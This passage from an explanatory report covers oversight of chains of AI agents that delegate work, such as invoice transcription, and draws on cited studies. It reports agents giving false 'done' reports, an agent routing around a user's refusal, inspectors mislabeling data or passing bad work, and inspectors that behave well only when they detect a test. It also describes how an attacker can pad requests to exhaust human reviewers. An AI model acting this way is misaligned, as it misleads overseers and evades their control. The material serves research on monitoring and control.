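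Each contractor is liable to whoever hired it. If C's mistake costs A $5,000, A claims the money from B, which can't excuse itself by blaming C. B can then claim from C. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan would also count the failure against B's record as a judge of subcontractors. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes rating a whole chain by its weakest member, so that a highly rated agent can't accept a demanding job and pass it to an unqualified one.

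In a long chain, the user can't reasonably audit an agent several links away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed in the contracts at which an agent must either take full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for new authority. Suppose C wants to send the handwritten invoices to a fourth agent, D. C must either agree to cover any loss that D or D's own subcontractors cause, or stop work until the business owner approves the transfer.

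A promise to cover losses is worth only what the agent can pay. An agent with no money risks nothing by promising, so it will promise more readily than a solvent one. Unless the agent's stake or insurance covers the possible loss, A should reject the promise and insist on asking the owner.

### How errors add up

Suppose the invoices pass through three agents, each of which handles 95% of them correctly and can't repair earlier mistakes. If the errors are independent, about 85.7% (0.95³) of the invoices come out right, which leaves about 143 of the 1,000 wrong.

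Checks at every link help considerably. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the calculation. If a link succeeds with probability *r* and a check catches a share *v* of its errors, the link's success rate rises to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*).

A check that catches 80% of errors, each of which the agent then corrects, raises a 95% link to 99%.

| Links in the chain | Correct with no checks | Correct with a check at every link |
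|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

Whether the agents' errors are independent matters less here than in voting. If three unchecked agents each spoil 5% of the invoices, together they spoil at most 15%, barely more than the 14.3% expected with independent errors. If all three fail on the same invoices, they spoil only 5%. But a checker that shares C's weaknesses will still miss many of C's errors.

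Instructions can degrade in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handover lost 3% of what the user intended, a figure chosen for illustration, a chain of five agents would lose about 14%. The book proposes that at least one agent in the chain verify the work against an independent source. For the invoices, that source could be the scans and the owner's instructions in their original wording.

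*Lost in Delegation* (2026) measured a related problem in agents that search the web. When a page refused access, agents working alone still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% for agents that had delegated the search. A delegating agent sees only its subcontractor's final response, not the error message it would have seen working alone. The affected questions may not have been equally hard in each setup, so the missing error messages may not explain the whole gap. Still, requiring subcontractors to list what they tried and couldn't do would take little effort.

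### A signature without a check

Reid and colleagues point out that signing a record doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. It only commits the signer to the record's accuracy. Suppose one in ten of C's batches is bad, and a real check would catch 90% of the bad ones without refusing any good ones. The value of B's signature then depends on how often B actually checks before signing:

| B checks before signing | Bad batches among those B signs |
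|---|---|
| Always | 1.1% |
| Half the time | 5.8% |
| Never | 10% |

If B never checks, its signature says nothing about the quality of C's work, though it still tells A whom to claim from.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten software fixes that agents in a working system had reported as done. Four failed a simple check that the code named in the report existed and that the program used it. Ten cases from one system are too few to estimate a general rate. But a false report can do lasting damage. Yang and colleagues note that whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the actions behind it, and in a chain, that reader is A.

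Having another model read the report may not help. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave verifier models 46 false answers that agents had written after a tool described its results misleadingly. Verifiers that saw only the output accepted 96% of these answers when asked whether they were supported, and 98% when asked whether they were correct. When verifiers also saw the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported but none as correct. The test included no true answers, so it doesn't show how many of those the verifiers would have rejected.

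A should therefore ask B for evidence as well as a quality score. A list of 80 records that B says it compared with the scans is weak evidence, since B could have copied C's values. A could also ask for a detail that appears on each scan but not in C's table, such as the supplier's phone number. B then has to open the scans, and A can verify five of the details for about $2.50. B could still skip the comparison, but doing so would save it much less.

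### Retry, stop or ask

Tomašev and colleagues say an agent must stop or call a human when an irreversible, critical task fails. If the failure is reversible, the delegator can automatically give the task to another subcontractor. For example, the delegator can reassign a badly transcribed table, but it should wait for a person before paying an unfamiliar account.

Retries need a limit, because a task can pass back and forth between barely qualified subcontractors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods and higher fees for frequent reassignment. If three subcontractors fail on the same invoices, the delegator should probably look at the scans before hiring a fourth.

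This criterion doesn't settle what to do when nothing has failed but the agent has some doubt. A cost rule can. The agent should ask for a review when

chance of an error × loss × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review.

Suppose a supplier's invoice shows a new bank account, and after automatic checks there is still a 2% chance that paying it would lose $5,000. The expected loss is $100. A reviewer who catches 80% of such errors saves $80 on average, so a $25 review is worth paying for. The same is true at any error risk above 0.625%, so the agent should ask a reviewer unless it is more than about 99.4% sure the payment is correct.

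*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the simpler rule for a reviewer who is always right. The agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − (cost of the review / cost of an error), which is 99.5% here. Both rules require the agent's confidence to be accurate. An agent that is 99.9% sure when it should be 98% sure will value the review at $4 and won't ask.

Whether to call a human also depends on whether the person would take over the job or only check it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can hand its task to a more senior one. The junior should do so only if the senior is sufficiently more reliable. If a person doing the job from scratch would get it right 97% of the time, an agent that is 98% sure should keep the job but still have its work checked.

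When review time is limited, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) recommends sending the cases with the largest expected saving after the cost of the review. With the same reviewer and price:

| Doubt | Chance of an error | Possible loss | Value of a review | Gain after paying $25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bank account | 2% | $5,000 | $80 | $55 |
| Unusually large order | 0.1% | $50,000 | $40 | $15 |
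| Smudged amount | 10% | $400 | $32 | $7 |
| Uncertain department code | 30% | $50 | $12 | −$13 |

The department code is the entry most likely to be wrong, but it is the only one not worth asking about.

### How well people review

All these figures assume a reviewer who catches 80% of errors. For the new bank account, the $25 review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 25%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate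 of 13.6%, reviewing the new bank account would save $13.60 on average and cost $25.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a business owner protecting a bank account.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found better but imperfect results among 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Among the seven, they approved 88% of requests to call the airport but only 21% of requests to announce the trip publicly.

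Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. This group saw fewer requests than the people who decided on each action individually, yet it blocked less. Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful, although the groups' procedures also differed in other ways. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone's attention. If the owner already knows that an action is unacceptable, it is safer to forbid it than to be asked each time.

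In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that review fails when agents produce decisions faster than people can understand them. The reviewer still has the authority to approve each decision but no longer has time to understand it, so nobody is meaningfully responsible for it. They add that more automated tests can make this worse, because a busy reviewer looks at the test results instead of the work. Some software treats the words "tests: pass" in an agent's message as proof that the tests ran.

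Romanchuk and Bondar predict an abrupt change once the workload passes a threshold, but they offer no data. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, which suggests that overload is only part of the problem. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that automated tests also catch defects, so a delegator that mainly wants to avoid losses may still benefit from adding them.

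They see three options: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches, or let the system decide and hold the organization liable. Batch responsibility suits the invoices. The owner can approve one payment run instead of 1,000 separate payments, after seeing the results of an 80-record sample and a list of changed bank accounts. People may also consider decisions at this level more carefully. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests.

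### Fewer and better questions

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer began to tire after 25 requests, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

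This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so the percentages don't predict how real reviewers would perform. But Anthropic's test supports the assumption that people catch less as requests accumulate.

We can also use the simulation's assumptions to estimate the cost of an unnecessary question. Suppose a reviewer who is already past capacity gets one routine request before 20 important ones, each with an expected loss of $100. The extra request lowers the chance of catching each later error by two percentage points. This costs 20 × 2% × $100 = $40, plus $25 for the review itself.

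An attacker can exploit this by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The content of each question matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains.

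To make a useful request about the new bank account, the agent would tell the owner that it is about to pay $5,000 to an account that isn't on the owner's list, and that the bank can't recall the payment. It would show the scan beside the old account details and say that nobody has phoned the supplier. It would then ask whether the new account is correct, and explain that the payment will wait if the owner doesn't answer. The request would include the missing facts and a direct question about correctness, the two things that eliminated false acceptance in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, though that experiment tested models, not people.

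The owner should also be able to do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system in which a person can change an action's details or add information before it runs. If the owner refuses, the refusal should state what the agent may not do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), after a user refused several requests, the agent continued by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. An instruction such as "Don't pay this supplier until I have phoned them" leaves the agent less room to do this than rejecting a single transfer.

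Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. If the owner catches only four of 20 planted errors, the agent should use a catch rate of 20% in the cost rule instead of 80%. Reviewing the new bank account is then worth $20, which is less than it costs, so the agent should hold the payment until it can confirm the account another way.

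## Training and auditing an agent's judgement of others' work

A person can review only a small share of an agent's decisions, so another agent has to review most of them. The delegator may judge the work itself or hire an inspector, an agent that checks deliverables and recommends accepting or refusing them. Either way, the delegator has to decide whom to believe, and current models are uneven at this.

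### Whom agents believe

Epistemic vigilance is psychologists' term for the habit of monitoring other people's reliability and motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) applies the term to AI agents, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of this vigilance with Claude models.

In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic compared the agents' choices with the results of two rules: trust every scout, or ignore the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the lies became more frequent, Claude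 Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to as low as 62%.

The second test measured whether agents would act on facts that only one of them held. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts all four knew favored the worse option, but facts known to only one agent each should have led the group to the better one. Over 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups' errors came from failing to share the decisive facts or to act on them.

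More discussion among agents doesn't reliably improve their judgement. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that groups of honest agents combined their evidence well, but discussion reinforced the direction set by the first round of evidence, even when one member was a deceiver. Adding another judge may not help either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a majority vote of five misled agents accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors, depending on the model. An extra judge that could read the original evidence still accepted 58% to 70%.

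Anthropic argues that telling agents to be more skeptical would fix the first problem but worsen the second, because an agent that doubts everyone also doubts the lone colleague who is right. It did not test such an instruction, but *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured a similar effect in agents whose users challenged their answers. When agents were required to have evidence before conceding, they conceded less often both to users who were wrong and to users who were right. Prompts mainly changed how readily the agents conceded, not how well they told good challenges from bad ones.

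Suppose three agents approve an invoice and a fourth objects that the business already paid it last month. A delegator that dismisses half of all lone objections will dismiss half of the correct ones. It would do better to ask for the date of the earlier payment and look it up. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, claims that agents couldn't verify, such as a citation or a credential, swayed them most, so giving agents a way to look things up may help more than warning them.

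The delegator should also read the evidence itself. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), strong models that opened a forged file noticed that it had no stated source and almost never believed it. When a weaker subagent summarized the file for them, only 96 of 180 summaries mentioned the missing source, and the strong model adopted the false claim 75 times. This problem did not occur when the subagent was as strong as the delegator.

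*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trains agents to judge their peers by past interactions, which are a better guide than the brand names that swayed the delegators Mao and colleagues studied. But the agents may rely too heavily on a peer that has always been right, which is a risk if that peer later fails or an attacker takes control of it.

### Why an inspector stops checking

An agent's good judgement only helps if it checks the work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between a solver, which can do its task properly or cheat, and an auditor, which decides whether to check. The solver gains from cheating but is penalised if an audit exposes it. The auditor is rewarded for catching bad work, but every audit reduces its payoff. Neither can commit to a strategy in advance.

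In the invoice example, the inspector can check 80 records of a batch for $40. A batch from the $20 model contains about 100 wrong records, which would cost the delegator $1,000, and the check exposes such a batch 99% of the time. If a share *c* of batches is bad, a check pays for itself when

*c* × 99% × $1,000 > $40, that is, when *c* > 4%.

If fewer than 4% of batches are bad, the verifier's dilemma applies, so an inspector that compares costs with savings stops checking and cheating increases. If more than 4% are bad, the inspector checks every batch and cheating is no longer profitable. The two sides can settle only where 4% of batches are bad and the inspector checks at the audit rate from the deterrence rule, which makes honest and cheap work equally profitable.

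The stake affects only how often the inspector checks, and the cost of a check affects only how often subcontractors cheat:

| Stake | Cost of a check | Batches checked | Bad batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | 51% | 4% |
| $200 | $40 | 25% | 4% |
| $800 | $40 | 10% | 4% |
| $0 | $20 | 51% | 2% |

A larger penalty therefore reduces checking but leaves cheating unchanged, a result known as the paradox of penalties. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that this happens because each side must choose the rate that leaves the other indifferent, so each side's rate depends only on the other's payoffs.

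Agarwal and colleagues point out that two learning systems may circle around such a balance without reaching it, so the 4% is not a forecast. They also cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts. A stake therefore probably deters some cheating even when the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate.

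Committing to a checking rate still roughly halves the delegator's costs. If an ordinary program picks slightly more than 51% of batches at random for checking, however many clean results have come in, cheating is unprofitable and the checks cost the delegator about $20 per batch. Without commitment, the checks and the remaining losses cost it about $40 per batch, whatever the stake. The delegator should therefore let the program choose the batches and ask the inspector only to judge the ones it receives.

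### Paying the inspector

If the inspector does choose what to check, the delegator can influence it through its pay. Suppose an outside inspector covers the cost of its own checks and earns a bounty for every bad batch it catches. A $1,000 bounty gives it the same incentive as the delegator. A larger one makes checking worthwhile even when cheating is rarer:

| Bounty | Bad batches | Average bounty cost per batch | Average loss from undetected bad batches | Total per batch |
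|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4% | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| $2,000 | 2% | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| $4,000 | 1% | $20 | $5 | $25 |

The average bounty cost stays the same because the inspector earns larger bounties less often. As the bounty grows, the total cost approaches the $20 the delegator would pay if it could commit.

A large bounty also rewards fraud. The inspector could ask a subcontractor to deliver a bad batch, report it and share the money. The subcontractor would give up $80 of honest profit and spend $20 on the cheap model, so without a stake the pair would gain from any bounty above $100. With a $1,000 bounty, the stake would have to be at least $900 to make this unprofitable. The stake is useful here even though it doesn't lower the rate of cheating in the simple game.

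A penalty for false alarms should apply when the inspector refuses good work, not when it checks a batch and finds nothing wrong. If the inspector lost $100 each time it checked a good batch, it would check only when about 13% of batches were bad, and cheating would rise to that level.

A second inspector hired to watch the first may also be untrustworthy. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considers selfish monitors who each watch the next and can make corrupt deals with their neighbors. He proves that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. His assumptions are harsh, but a chain of hired inspectors should still end with a check by the delegator itself.

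Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designs a contract that makes a monitor responsible for its monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor sees. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the contract works by occasionally arranging a violation and testing whether the monitor reports it, much as TrueBit plants errors for its checkers.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

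Agarwal and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, to play the game as solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a program for each task or declined it. The auditor then read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Reference tests determined whether the program was correct, and both models received rewards that depended on what each had done.

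A controller picked one of eight sets of rewards for each of 80 rounds, favoring those that had recently produced good outcomes. The researchers scored a correct program that the auditor left alone as 1, a caught error as 0.5, a declined task as 0.1, a false alarm as −0.3 and a missed error as −1.

With these changing rewards, the solver went from submitting wrong programs in 61.9% of samples to 28.6% on problems held back from training. The rate ended close to 60% in all three comparison runs. Two of those runs trained both models with fixed rewards, and the third trained only the solver. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent programming problems, this solver submitted wrong programs 56.8% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver from one of the fixed-reward runs.

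Much of the improvement came from the solver declining hard tasks, which it chose fairly well. When the researchers forced it to attempt those tasks, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks. But it declined so many LiveCodeBench problems that it solved fewer in total than the solver from that fixed-reward run.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that an auditor can learn to judge work than that a solver can learn when to refuse a job. The researchers paired solvers and auditors from different points in training. Later solvers scored much better, whichever auditor they worked with, but the auditors' average score peaked at round 22 and then fell slightly. The researchers also did only one full training run for each method.

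In one failed run with a fixed set of rewards, the auditor stayed silent on 99.7% of programs by the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to too little incentive to keep looking for errors once correct programs became common. However, about 60% of the solver's samples on the held-back problems were still wrong at the end, so a shortage of errors can't be the whole reason. The rewards themselves favored silence. The auditor gained 0.05 for staying silent about a correct program and lost nothing for staying silent about a wrong one, but it lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test. A weak auditor that often writes bad tests therefore scores best by writing none.

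### Signals that teach an inspector

An inspector's training should penalize both kinds of error in proportion to the harm they do. If accepting a bad invoice batch costs $1,000 and refusing a good one costs $120, the inspector should refuse a batch when its chance *q* of being bad satisfies

*q* × $1,000 > (1 − *q*) × $120, that is, when *q* > 10.7%.

The inspector learns to refuse everything if only false acceptances lose points, and to approve everything if only false rejections do. A reward for saying "I don't know" can be just as harmful. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, a solver trained alone received a tenth of a point for each task it declined, and ended up declining 97.5% of them.

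The inspector also has to know how sure it is, because the decision to call a human depends on it. The delegator can ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and score it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the batch is good, 0 if it is bad). Suppose the inspector believes that a batch has an 80% chance of being good. If it says 80%, its expected penalty is

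0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

If the inspector reports 100%, its expected penalty is 0.20, and if it reports 50%, the expected penalty is 0.25. Its expected penalty is lowest when it reports the probability it believes.

Any such score requires the delegator to find out whether the batch was good. Sometimes later events reveal this, as when a payment bounces in March because of a wrong account number, showing that the delegator should not have accepted the batch in January. Such evidence is realistic, but it comes late and covers only accepted work. The delegator won't discover that a refused batch was good unless it has the batch checked again. Batches that nobody has rechecked should not count as correct in the training data, or the inspector will learn to repeat its own oversights.

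When the delegator plants defects, it knows the right answer at once, and it can make as many examples as it likes. But planted defects distort the inspector's sense of how common bad work is. If half the batches in training are bad, the inspector may report a 50% risk for a batch whose real risk is 4%, the rate of bad batches in the market. The delegator should train or adjust the inspector's confidence on a realistic mixture of good and bad batches.

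Records of real delegation are another possible source. *K2-Horizon* generated training data for its models by having Kimi K3 solve 908 coding tasks as a "parent" agent that could give bounded pieces of work to "child" agents. One type of child investigated a question about the code, and the other made a change. The parent had instructions to verify the important details in a child's report before relying on them. The collection has 908 parent sessions and 2,133 child sessions.

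A model can learn from these records how to divide work and use a report. Some presumably also show careful checking, but the labels don't depend on it. A parent session is labelled correct if the final code passes the task's tests, and every child session inherits its parent's label. A child that reported something false is therefore still labelled correct if its parent succeeded. Parents whose code passes get the same label whether they checked every report or none. The *K2-Horizon* team also used trajectories from failed attempts in much of its training, to teach useful habits as well as correct answers.

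Teaching a parent agent to check work would require a separate verdict on each child agent's report. Trainers could also change one fact in some reports, for example by naming the wrong file as the source of a bug, and reward the parent for finding the error. They would also need to reward the parent for accepting unaltered reports, or it would learn to redo everything.

### Auditing the inspector

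However the delegator trains or chooses its inspector, it needs evidence that the inspector does its job, starting with a log. For each decision, the log should include a hash of the file the inspector judged, the records it compared, the errors it found, its verdict, its reasons and its stated confidence. The delegator's own software should record which scans the inspector opened.

The hash matters because genuine evidence can be about something other than the work under review. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had uploaded its work to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked. Another agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, based on a health check of the previous version. An inspector that checked only whether the tests and the health check were real would have approved both.

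A log also helps against an inspector that knowingly passes bad work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes mislabeling of data by frontier models among its case studies, so this possibility is more than theoretical. If the log lists five wrong records and the contract allows two, a simple program can flag an approval as inconsistent. The program can't do this if the inspector leaves the errors out of the log, so the delegator also needs tests whose answers it knows.

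The delegator should measure false acceptances and false rejections separately, because a worse inspector can have higher overall accuracy. If 4% of batches are bad, an inspector that approves everything is right 96% of the time. An inspector that catches 90% of the bad batches and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones is far more useful, but it is right only 94.8% of the time.

To measure false acceptances, the delegator can plant defects without telling the inspector, just as known-answer tasks test a worker. An inspector with miss rate *m* finds all of *n* independent defects with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. If it finds all 300 planted defects, the delegator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, because an inspector that missed 1% or more would find them all less than 5% of the time.

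| Planted defects | Missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

This limit applies only to the kind of defect the delegator planted. An inspector that finds 300 altered digits may still miss a duplicated invoice or obey an instruction hidden in a payment note. If the delegator divides the 300 equally among five kinds of defect and the inspector finds them all, the limit for each kind rises to about 4.9%. The delegator can measure false rejections in the same way, by submitting batches it knows to be good.

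### Checking accepted work again

Planted defects can't cover kinds of error that nobody thought of, so the delegator should also re-examine some of the work the inspector approved. Agarwal and colleagues propose a procedure for this but did not test it. A more reliable judge, such as a person, reviews everything the inspector flags and a random share of the work it passes. That share is chosen after the inspector gives its verdict, and neither the worker nor the inspector can see the choice. Both can be penalized for an error found in this second review.

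The delegator has to weight the results, because the judge sees all the refused work but only some of the accepted work. Suppose the inspector accepts 950 of 1,000 batches and refuses 50. The judge reviews 95 of the accepted batches, one in ten, and finds two bad ones. Each stands for ten, so the accepted batches probably include about 20 bad ones. If the judge also finds that 30 of the refused batches were bad and 20 were good, then

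miss rate = 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%,

false rejection rate = 20 / (20 + 930) ≈ 2.1%.

The first estimate is rough because it rests on two discoveries. The accepted batches could plausibly contain from two to about 70 bad ones. Reviewing more accepted batches would narrow the range, and the delegator can combine several months of results if the inspector's model hasn't changed. The estimates also leave out any errors the judge overlooks.

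### Inspectors that recognize a test

An inspector may behave well only when it notices that it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes a share *r* of the planted defects and always reports those, but misses a share *m* of all others. The delegator then measures a miss rate of (1 − *r*) × *m*. An inspector that misses 20% of real defects but recognizes nine out of ten planted ones appears to miss only 2%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since planted defects may be easier to spot, for example when someone changed a total but forgot the line items.

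Developers of tests for AI models have the same problem. In January 2026, Anthropic updated Petri, its tool for auditing models' behavior, partly to counter models' awareness that they were being evaluated. In March, it published a measure of how easily audit transcripts can be told apart from transcripts of real use, and tested whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments made the audits more realistic.

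A delegator can run a simple version of this measurement by making 100 pairs of invoice tables, each pair with one natural error and one planted error, and asking a capable model which error is planted. A model that gets about 50 right is guessing, but if it gets 80 right, the inspector can probably recognize many of the planted errors too.

The best planted defects are copies of mistakes that earlier subcontractors made. The delegator can save these mistakes and insert them into new tables, changing any related figures to match. The altered tables should reach the inspector by the usual route, at the usual times and under ordinary subcontractors' names. Otherwise, the inspector could recognise the tests however realistic the errors are, for example if every test arrives on a Monday from an account with no history.

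Re-examining accepted work avoids the problem, because the batches are real and are chosen after the inspector has given its verdict. It is slower and more expensive than planting defects, since the second reviewer has to look through many good batches to find a few bad ones. But if an inspector finds every planted defect and the second review suggests that it misses 40% of bad batches, the delegator should trust the second review and find out how the planted defects differ from real ones.
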